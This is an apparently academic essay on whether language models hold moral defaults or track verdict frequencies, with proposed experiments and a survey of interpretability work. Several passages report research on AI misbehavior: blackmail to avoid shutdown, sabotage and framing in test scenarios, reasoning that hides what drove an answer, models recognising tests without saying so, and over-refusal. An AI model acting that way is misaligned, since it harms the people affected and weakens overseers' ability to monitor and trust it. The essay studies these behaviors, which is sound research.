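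*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) also asked about 500 real topics, such as hours of television per day, and tested 15 models. According to the project's own summary, each model's picks tended toward what that model called ideal, more strongly in larger models and after instruction training.

The results for real quantities are less convincing than those for the invented hobby, because the model may just have a habit of answering 3. An early version of the paper includes a run in which the model always gave its most probable answer. It put the average number of lies a person tells in a week at 11.2 and the ideal at zero, and then picked 3. But it also picked 3 for the number of books a person reads in a year and for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, and it picked 4 for the number of calories a person eats in a day. Whenever the average is high and the ideal is zero, a habitual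 answer of 3 is counted as a pull toward the ideal.

The glubbing result is still evidence against pure frequency tracking, if that means copying the frequencies in the list. The numbers had the same distribution in every version, so copying their frequencies would have given the same answer each time. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 tracks frequencies that depend on context, because the grades are part of the context. In GPT-4's training text, people who choose from a graded list probably tend to choose something with a good grade. The project's summary doesn't settle where the ideals come from, and lists frequency effects among the possibilities.

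The pull is also not evidence of a default, because the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would treat 20 hours of glubbing as something to explain. The result looks more like a compromise between two numbers. People's judgments of normality seem to involve a similar compromise, so a model could have learned it from them. The ideal also often differs from what is normal. Never lying may be ideal, but a person who tells one white lie a week is hardly abnormal.

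A small change would make the experiment a closer test of a default. Suppose the list has no grades, and 70 of the 100 people glub for about ten hours because they have injured their wrists, while the other 30 glub for about 45. The average is then 20.5 hours and the most common figure is about ten. If GPT-4 gave 45 hours as the time people normally glub, it would be excluding the majority because an injury explains their low numbers. It should still give "about ten" when asked to predict the hours of the next person from the same group, just as someone waiting for Tim during the roadworks should expect him to be late.

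### Varying the verdicts themselves

The equivalent experiment on morality would change the verdicts in the training data. It needs an act that no model has read about, such as "dorving" a neighbor's lamp, and a way to make one verdict the default without making it common, such as controlling which verdict people explain. The network could learn from 1,000 bare records of the form "Ann dorved Bo's lamp, and that was wrong", together with 100 separate texts that explain only one verdict. In one version, these texts explain why somebody did nothing wrong, for example because it was raining. In the other, they use the same reasons to explain why somebody did wrong. The table gives the predictions for an unmarked case, assuming that a default learner treats whatever people explain as the exception.

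| Bare records with "wrong" | Verdict that the 100 texts explain | Share of "wrong" in all 1,100 texts | Frequency tracking predicts | A default predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | "Not wrong" | 73% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 800 of 1,000 | "Wrong" | 82% | Wrong | Not wrong |
| 200 of 1,000 | "Not wrong" | 18% | Not wrong | Wrong |
| 200 of 1,000 | "Wrong" | 27% | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The second and third rows separate the two explanations. Every text that explains why an act was not wrong adds one to the count for "not wrong", so with 200 condemnations in the bare records, frequency tracking predicts a lower probability of "wrong" in the third row than in the fourth, while a default predicts a higher one. Even a small difference between these two rows would therefore favor one explanation, provided that the researchers measured probabilities and not just the top answer.

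The bare records should contain no explanations. If only acquittals came with a reason, a missing reason would be a clue to the verdict, just as silence about the weather was in the village. GPT-4o did learn more from explained answers about torn shirts and flour than from bare ones, but that finding doesn't settle the matter, because people in that study explained their answers in both directions.

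The experiments on grammar suggest several other controls. Training on mostly "not wrong" might make a network output "not wrong" about everything, so researchers should also test it on acts the records never mention. They should compare 20 cases repeated ten times each with 200 different cases, because GPT-J seems to count occurrences where people count distinct words. They also need to train networks from different random starting points and test them at several stages of training, in case a network generalizes first and memorizes later. Finally, they could fit a tally and a default learner to the same records, as Hofmann and colleagues did with rules and analogies, and see which better predicts the network's answers.

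Repeating the experiment with facts instead of verdicts would show whether any effect is specific to morality. The records could list each lamp as red or blue, and the extra texts could give reasons why some were blue. If the network treated the explained color as the exception, as it did with verdicts, it would have learned something general about explanations that it could apply to moral verdicts.

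The meaning of a positive result depends on which network is tested. Nothing in the records would lead a network trained only on them to treat an explained verdict as exceptional, so it would also need training texts about many other invented acts for which explained verdicts are the exception. A language model that gave the default verdict might have learned from human writing that explained verdicts are usually rarer. The default would then have a statistical origin, even though the model's verdict on dorving would not be the most common one in the data.

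Counting verdicts in existing text would be an easier first step, since GPT-J's training data are public. The counts would be most useful for acts that writers mostly mention without blame, such as killing in accounts of games. If GPT-J still treated an unmarked killing as wrong, the counts alone could not explain it. But verdicts are much harder to count than endings. A novel may condemn a liar throughout without using the word "wrong", and if a program classifies such passages, the count will depend partly on how the program judges them. Counting also can't show that the frequencies *caused* the model's answer. To test that, researchers would have to train a new model on text in which the counts are reversed.

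## Evidence from the reasons models learn and give

The proposed experiment on dorving puts explanations into the training text to mark one verdict as the exception. Researchers can instead ask an existing model to explain its verdicts and see which ones it treats as needing an explanation. If lying is wrong by default, judging a lie in Diplomacy acceptable needs an explanation, but judging an ordinary lie wrong does not.

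### Removing the reason a model gives

The test uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In the village, Mara takes grain without asking during a flood in one case and on a dry day in the other. The researcher collects a verdict on each case, then asks the same question about both: which fact explains the verdict? Next, the researcher deletes the cited fact and asks for a new verdict in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.

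If the model cites the weather both times, and omitting the weather doesn't indicate what it was, the village records lead to these predictions.

| Original case | Fact deleted | Contextual tally | Default learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, "not wrong" | The flood | Stays "not wrong" (probability of "wrong" rises from 2% to 31%) | Changes to "wrong" |
| Dry day, "wrong" | The dry weather | Changes to "not wrong" (probability of "wrong" falls from 99% to 31%) | Stays "wrong" |

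Both deletions leave the same description, which is again the unmarked case. The test also checks the stated reason. If a model cites the dry weather and its verdict flips when that detail is deleted, the stated reason is accurate and the verdict doesn't come from a default.

A model with a default can still explain the ordinary case, for example by generating the reason that Mara did wrong because the keeper has to know how much grain is left. The sign of a default is that the model needs no further fact about that particular day.

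The deletions need controls. Irrelevant remarks made several models withdraw their agreement with "birds fly", so researchers should also delete a fact that the model did not cite. They should replace the flood with the keeper's quarantine, in case the verdict depends only on the word "flood". A verdict can stay the same after a good reason is deleted if another reason supports it. If the river was in flood and the keeper had also given permission, removing either fact leaves Mara with an excuse.

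### Right answers and right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a related distinction between "moral performance", which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and "moral competence", which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A high score on familiar dilemmas establishes only moral performance, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem.

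One of their examples is a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. This raises some concerns, such as what it will mean for the child that the same man is its biological father and its grandfather. Incest isn't one of them, although the case closely resembles stories about incest. A model that objects to it as incest is probably responding to that resemblance. The case is useful because few people have written about it.

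Competence in this sense differs from having a default. A contextual tally that sorts the village's cases by whether anyone could have asked the keeper relies on a morally relevant consideration but has no default. A default learner that has memorized "floods excuse" without the reason behind it has a default but little competence. The deletion test can therefore show that a model's verdict depends on the right fact without showing what the model would conclude if nobody mentioned that fact.

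### Training a model on reasons

Training on people's explanations gave mixed results in the study of torn shirts and flour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of reasons on a more serious problem. Anthropic had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In these scenarios, the model works on its own with software tools and can advance its goal by acting unethically. In other versions, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

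Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Both had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included text about them. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across the three kinds of scenario.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
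|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it behaves well and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training in the second row surprisingly barely helped, even though the model turned down a temptation very like the ones in the test in all of the roughly 10,000 examples. To get the better examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics while a model was writing the replies, then deleted the instructions before training. The conduct in the two sets was the same, but the new replies were more likely to discuss the model's values, while the old ones often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

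The advice in the last row is much less like the test. A user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks what to do, and the model, which has no tools, only gives advice. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit, while training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehavior on such audits. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

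Most of the benefit of the advice came from the last step in writing it, in which Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers left out this step, misbehavior was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have, and warns that Claude's behavior may not always match.

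They also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories in which AIs behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

### A default or richer data

If a model learned from this training that blackmail is wrong unless something excuses it, that would explain why advice to users affected the model's own behavior. The amount of data doesn't explain the effect, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set.

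But a reply that discusses ethics contains more information than one that doesn't. It names the features that matter, such as deception or the evasion of oversight, and gives a verdict on each. A contextual tally trained on such text has better categories, which apply equally to a user's dilemma and to the model's own. Without this discussion, the categories would have to be inferred from what 10,000 scenarios had in common, and "the assistant gets on with its assigned task" would fit many of them.

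The training may also have given the model a habit of discussing ethics before it acts. Once the model has written that using an affair as leverage would be coercion, the most likely continuation is a refusal, whether or not the model has a default. Researchers could test this by making the trained model act before it writes anything.

Blackmail was wrong in every test scenario, so a model with a strict rule against it would score as well as one with a default that allows exceptions, and so would a model that refused to do anything unusual. In a matched scenario, the engineer might ask the model to send a fake blackmail threat as part of a security drill that everyone involved has agreed to. A model that had learned why blackmail is wrong should be willing to help with the drill and should refuse if the participants withdraw their consent.

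Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the original misbehavior is close to frequency tracking. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Two results support this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, and adding stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior. A default against sabotage shouldn't depend on an irrelevant detail like the saboteur's name.

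The stories don't settle the question, because they include the characters' reasons as well as their good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Training on the same stories with the reasons removed would test whether the reasons matter. For the advice, a stricter control would keep all the verdicts and reasons but attach the reasons to the wrong dilemmas. If the misbehavior still fell to 1 percent, the model would have learned a general tendency to talk about ethics, and the connection between reasons and verdicts would have contributed nothing.

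It is also unclear how often training carries over this well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads the Anthropic team that studies the inside of its models, and wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when the company had newer models and more incidents to investigate. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on scenarios like those in the test, and succeeded after trying many versions of the data.

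Other researchers have also found training that carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train away ten problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods were selected through a long search on problems that are easy to measure, so their success doesn't contradict Lindsey's "often".

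Poor generalization is stronger evidence against a default than good generalization is for one. If a model condemns deception in a chat and then deceives someone while using tools, the simplest explanation is a tally that separates chats from tool use. A default that wrongly includes "in a chat" among its normal conditions could also explain the behavior, but it would be about as useful as the tally. Either a default or a tally with broad categories can explain good generalization.

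### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The deletion test assumes that a model may misreport its reasons, and there is good evidence that models do. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, ran a similar test in reverse. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark favoring one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. In the other cases, the reasoning presented the answer as if the model had reached it some other way.

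A moral version could add to the flood case that Mara is the person asking. Who asks has no bearing on whether she did wrong, so a default about grain gives the model no reason to change its verdict. If this detail makes the model less likely to answer "wrong" when the day is dry, and the model cites only her hunger, its explanation has left out something that affected the verdict.

Hints are an unusual influence, and a model may have learned that mentioning them is inappropriate. A model that doesn't mention a hint therefore might still mention a flood. But the study does show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. This matters especially for moral questions because human writing contains a respectable reason for nearly any verdict.

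Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contestant about 40 minutes. No earlier model AISI tested had solved problems that would take longer than about six minutes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better at this than earlier Claude models.

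Judging Mara takes far less work than solving a contest problem, so a current model could settle on "wrong" before it writes a word, and the reasons it then gives might not affect the verdict. Researchers can check this by asking for the verdict alone and comparing it with the verdict that follows an explanation. If the two always agree, the model didn't need to write the explanation to reach its verdict. The explanation may still be accurate, since a person who answers at once can often give the right reason afterward.

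AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, the result applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

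The reasons in *Teaching Claude Why* have the same limitation. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the models' extended private reasoning for the datasets they compared, so "reasoning" there means the explanation a user sees. The experiments show that training on such explanations changes what a model does, but not that the explanations it gives afterward cause its good behavior.

### Models that suspect a test

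A model may also answer differently because it suspects a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's alignment tests. He explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, which makes its near-zero blackmail rate even harder to interpret.

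AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Models don't always state this suspicion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

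Either explanation of moral verdicts can account for a model that judges differently when a case looks like a test. If the model tallies verdicts by context, looking like a test is one more feature of the case, and the usual verdict in tests is the cautious one. If the model has a default, it might apply it more strictly than usual when a case looks like a graded test. In both cases, the researcher learns how the model judges Mara when it is being tested, which may not be how it judges her when a village council uses it to decide whom to fine.

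Matched pairs help somewhat, because if the model is equally suspicious of the flood case and the dry case, suspicion alone can't explain why its verdicts differ. But suspicion can still hide a difference by making the model output "wrong" for both. A pair of stories about grain that differ in one sentence is also very obviously a test.

A better test would hide the cases in ordinary work. A researcher could give a model the village's accounts, with the flood noted beside some withdrawals, dry weather beside others, and nothing beside the rest, and ask it to list the withdrawals that the council should look into. The list would give the model's verdicts, and any notes it added without being asked would show which withdrawals it treats as needing an explanation. A default predicts that the model will list the withdrawals with no weather note and write an excuse only beside those from the flood.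 The researcher would still have to look at the model's internal activity to check for suspicion that it doesn't mention.

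## Evidence from inside the network

Verdicts and stated reasons are both outputs, and networks that work differently can produce the same outputs. A default might show up more directly in a network's internal activity. For example, if a model judged lies wrong by default, we might find a signal for "wrong" that switches on for any lie and is switched off by an agreement to play Diplomacy. Researchers have found a circuit with this structure in a language model, but it concerns unfamiliar names, not lies.

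### Probes, features and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which later layers work from. If the list has a thousand numbers, we can think of it as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the hidden states for a text about Texas will lie further along one of these directions than those for a text about California.

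A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about a text from the network's hidden state. To build one for lying, a researcher collects hidden states from stories with and without a lie, then fits a weight to each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for the stories with lies. If the probe works on new stories, the hidden state contains information about lying, but the network may not use that information.

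A researcher who builds a probe has to choose the concept in advance, but learned features don't require this. A separate program, often a "sparse autoencoder", learns a large collection of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them, which always leaves out part of the state. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas", based on their own interpretation.

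Researchers can intervene on a network by adding a direction to its hidden state, removing one, or copying activity from one prompt into another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended on the model's representation of Texas, whereas a probe could only have detected that representation in the hidden state.

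### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologized and answered that it could find no definite record of him. But when they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Guessing makes sense for a text predictor, since the name of a sport nearly always follows those words. Developers train chat models not to guess, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that this training had produced.

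They traced connections in a "replacement model", which substitutes 30 million learned features for parts of the network so that researchers can follow how the features affect each other. (*Circuit Tracing* describes the method.) The circuit works roughly like this:

1. The chat format activates features for a conversation between a user and an assistant.
2. These features directly activate "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
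3. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen "can't answer".
4. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for that person as well. They activate "known answer" features, which inhibit both "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer".
5. If nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features, they outweigh the features that promote naming a sport, and the model apologizes. Otherwise it answers "Basketball".

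Most of the interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

Refusal is the default here, and familiarity with a name defeats it. The model does not have to establish that a name is unfamiliar before refusing. Refusal may even be the default despite being appropriate for only a minority of questions, since people probably ask chatbots mostly about things the models can answer. But nobody has counted, and the result would depend on whether they counted questions or names, because most names in a telephone directory belong to people no model has read about.

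Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In each model, some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the "unknown" features was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on a nonexistent film called "20 Angry Men".

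Strengthening that feature in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened ten random features by the same amount. They also found part of the mechanism, which is that the "unknown" feature reduces attention to the name in some components that normally fetch facts from the place where the name occurs. The features came from the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, yet they affected refusals in the chat version, so the later training seems to have reused a distinction already present in the network.

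The circuit fails when its defeater is active for the wrong reason. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that his name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features. When they suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. The default was sound in Karpathy's case, but a familiar name suspended it when only knowledge of the answer should have. A learner that excuses Mara whenever a record contains the word "flood" makes the same mistake.

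This account of Haiku is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish the successes.

### Whether wiring can answer the collapse argument

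McKeever and Ridge argued that "on unless defeated" and "off unless enabled" describe the same pattern of verdicts. Examining a circuit may not settle which description is right, even though inhibiting and activating connections are physically different. A very small example shows that the kind of connection can depend on how the network codes its information.

A hypothetical unit has two inputs, C and K. C is 1 if the text is a question in a chat and 0 if it isn't, and K is 1 if the name is familiar and 0 if it isn't. The unit outputs "can't answer" when C − K is greater than 0.5. Another network could code unfamiliarity instead, as U = 1 − K. Since C − K equals C + U − 1, a unit in that network would give the same outputs if it produced "can't answer" when C + U is greater than 1.5.

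| Question in a chat? | Familiar name? | C − K | C + U | Output "can't answer"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | −1 | 0 | No |

When the input is K, a question in a chat turns the refusal on unless familiarity inhibits it. When the input is U, the refusal also needs unfamiliarity to enable it.

The two units respond differently to damage. If a researcher cuts the connection that carries K or U, the unit receives zero. In the network that uses K, zero means "unfamiliar", so the unit outputs "can't answer" even for Michael Jordan. In the network that uses U, zero means "familiar", so the unit never outputs "can't answer", even for Michael Batkin. This physical difference shows only which state each network codes as zero. It doesn't show that the networks have different defaults, because a default is what a network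 concludes when it has no information, and zero need not mean "no information".

Setting the input to its average avoids the dependence on coding. If 70 percent of the names in the test are familiar, the average of K is 0.7 and the average of U is 0.3, and neither unit produces a refusal. If 30 percent are familiar, both do. The supposed default is therefore a fact about frequency, since it depends on the researcher's mix of test questions.

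A better baseline is the activity that the network has in an unmarked case. For the village, a researcher would find where the network represents the weather, record the activity there on a question that doesn't mention the weather, and copy it into the flood case and the dry case. If both verdicts become "wrong", the network treats silence as it treats a dry day. A contextual tally trained on records in which silence is no clue would give "not wrong" both times. This baseline works under either coding, and it supplies the row that was missing from McKeever and Ridge's table, in which nobody knows whether the defeater is present. (Names don't allow such a clean test, because no model could answer a question that left open whom it was about.)

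Real networks are also more complicated than the unit, since they can have separate features for familiar and unfamiliar names. Both kinds are inactive in most text, so researchers could silence both and see whether the refusal remains. It should remain in the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe, because the chat format activates "can't answer" directly. Gemma 2 2B may work differently. It refused far fewer questions about unknown items after Ferrando and colleagues altered its weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction. The "known" feature should have been inactive on those questions too, so the result suggests that unfamiliarity enables refusal in Gemma. Alternatively, the alteration may have set the direction to a value that represents "familiar" in the network, which is the same problem that arose with zero.

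So a network can have a default that its final pattern of verdicts doesn't reveal, but an inhibiting connection isn't enough to establish one. A physical default also need not be a normic one. The log-odds of "wrong" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "not wrong". In the village records, this is 4.6 on ordinary days and −3.9 during floods. A contextual tally could therefore compute 4.6 − 8.5F, where F is 1 in a flood and 0 otherwise. Here "wrong" is on unless a flood inhibits it, although both numbers come straight from the frequencies. If F also stayed at 0 when a question left out the weather, the tally would return "wrong" for Mara, at least until training records that omitted the weather corrected it.

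### A rule with a list of exceptions

A network can also learn a general rule and store the exceptions one by one. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, showed this with small networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13. The researchers replaced some answers in the training data with random numbers, so the data might include 60 + 50 = 41.

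In one set of experiments, Doshi and colleagues trained networks on half of all possible sums, with random answers for 35 percent of those sums. One network learned to answer nearly every new sum correctly but still reproduced the wrong answers from its training. It used different groups of neurons for the two tasks. In one group, the weights rose and fell in regular waves as the numbers increased, a known way to do this kind of addition. In the other, the weights were irregular. When the researchers removed the irregular neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but could still add. It lost the ability to add when they removed the regular neurons first, but it still reproduced the wrong answers.

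This network had a rule and a list of exceptions, but no normic default. Nothing explains why 60 + 50 should be 41, and the exception has no bearing on 60 + 51. By contrast, the reason floods excuse Mara also covers the keeper's quarantine, even though no record mentions it.

The rule was also the most common pattern in the data, since about 65 percent of the answers followed it and the rest were scattered over all the numbers. When the researchers corrupted too many answers, the networks memorized everything and could no longer do new sums. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a network can learn a default that most cases depart from. Exceptions with a common explanation might interfere less with learning the default than random ones do, and the proposed experiment on dorving would test this.

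Some training methods, such as weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large weights, remove the stored exceptions. With enough weight decay, hardly any irregular neurons remained, and the network gave the correct answer to 60 + 50, which is 13, even though its training data contained only the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell to about 65 percent on the training data but was 100 percent on new sums. A network trained this way on the village records might likewise ignore the three acquittals on ordinary days. The penalty would have the same effect on any verdicts that fit no simple pattern, even though the result could look like commitment to a default.

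### How models represent moral matters

Researchers studying moral judgment have mostly looked for the parts of a network that handle it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether those parts are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, some involved another norm, such as manners or prudence, and the rest did not concern anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without being told the intended category of each, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

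In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that seemed most specific to moral verdicts. (An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.) These heads were just as important for the other norms. Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair concerned morality or manners. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

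If these models have a default against lying, it may therefore depend on general machinery for telling good from bad rather than on a separate module for ethics. Looking for the default among "moral" features could easily mislead a researcher, because the learned features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt and much less to what the phrase was about.

Other studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the directions for these categories reliably shifted the models' moral outputs. It concludes that models are not merely "stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". That may be right, but the result isn't evidence against frequency tracking, because a contextual tally needs well-organized categories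 too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six categories and found that the arrangement of the directions reflected the statistics of the training text. It found no evidence of the broader grouping that the theory predicts, but the test was weak because there were only ten possible groupings to compare.

In that study, the direction for a moral dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two concerns in conflict. This effect was 2.7 times as strong as for a mismatched pair of concerns. The study's interpretation is that the models represent the tension and not a judgment that has already resolved it. The same method might distinguish an outweighed reason from a cancelled one. If a model treats a lie that saves a life as wrong in one respect but right on balance, a direction for "the dishonesty counts against this"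 should remain active. That direction should be weak in a bluffing game, even though a direction for "someone said something false" is active in both cases.

A refusal is also an unreliable sign of a moral verdict. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it along different directions. Changing the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while changing the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that assessment. According to the paper's LessWrong summary, a model may internally judge a request harmless and refuse it anyway. Some over-refusals may happen this way. For example, a model that refuses to discuss killing in a video game might have a good default about killing and a separate habit of refusing.

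Lindsey and colleagues describe a mechanism for refusing harmful requests that contrasts with the "can't answer" circuit. In Haiku, features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. Many of the specific features seem to come from the initial training on text, and the general ones from later training. Haiku may therefore begin an answer with "I apologize" either because nothing has suppressed a default refusal or because something has triggered one, and its outputs alone would not show which.

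### Testing a moral default with its defeaters

Nobody seems to have tested a moral default together with its defeaters inside a network. The closest study is by Sauter and Schirmer, who found that added context made most models more willing to break moral rules. They also looked for a direction behind this effect in the hidden states of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each dilemma, they subtracted the hidden state without the added context from the hidden state with it. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context changed the model's choice more.

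On 32 new dilemmas with added context, adding the resulting direction made the model even more likely to break the rule. Subtracting it weakened the effect of the context and, at high strengths, reversed it, making the model less likely to break the rule than it was without the added context. The intervention lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by one to three percentage points.

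The reversal suggests that the direction does more than control sensitivity to context. If subtracting it only made the model ignore the context, the effect should have stopped at zero. The direction may instead push the model toward breaking rules in general. Most of the added context was also unsuitable for testing a defeater. Learning that the hostages are the agent's own family gives the agent a stronger reason to kill the kidnapper, but it doesn't cancel the reason not to kill.

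A better test would use cases in which a single fact cancels the reason. Researchers could look for features that represent consent to being deceived, then activate or suppress them in several kinds of lie. The table compares a default with consent as a general defeater to a rule with separately stored exceptions.

| Case | Change to the consent features | Default with a general defeater | Rule with stored exceptions |
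|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked lie | Activate | Changes to "permissible" | Stays "wrong" |
| Bluff in poker | Suppress | Changes to "wrong" | Stays "permissible" |
| Bluff in an invented game | Suppress | Changes to "wrong" | "Wrong" even before the change |
| Lie to a murderer at the door | Suppress | Stays "permissible" | Stays "permissible" |

The murderer case is a control. If suppressing the consent features also made the model label that lie "wrong", the intervention would just be making the model stricter. The researchers should compare the effects with those of random features at the same strength, as Ferrando and colleagues did. Liga and colleagues recommend identifying components on one set of cases and testing them on another, because using the same cases for both makes components look more specific than they are. They also found that control prompts need the same wording around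 the phrase of interest.

A contextual tally that sorted lies by consent would also pass this test. To distinguish it from a default, the researchers would have to copy in activity from an unmarked case, as with the village weather. They would also have to use a network trained on data in which most lies are innocent and the lack of a mark gives no evidence about whether a lie is innocent.

### Several explanations can fit one network

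The results of Liga and colleagues illustrate that a network can represent information that has little effect on its judgments. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", their models gave the highest probability to the right kind of norm 81 to 92 percent of the time, so they had the information. The researchers then removed or exchanged the direction that carries it in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair, but only by 2 to 11 percent. A probe for "conditions are normal" could be just as accurate even if the information it detects has equally little effect on a model's verdicts.

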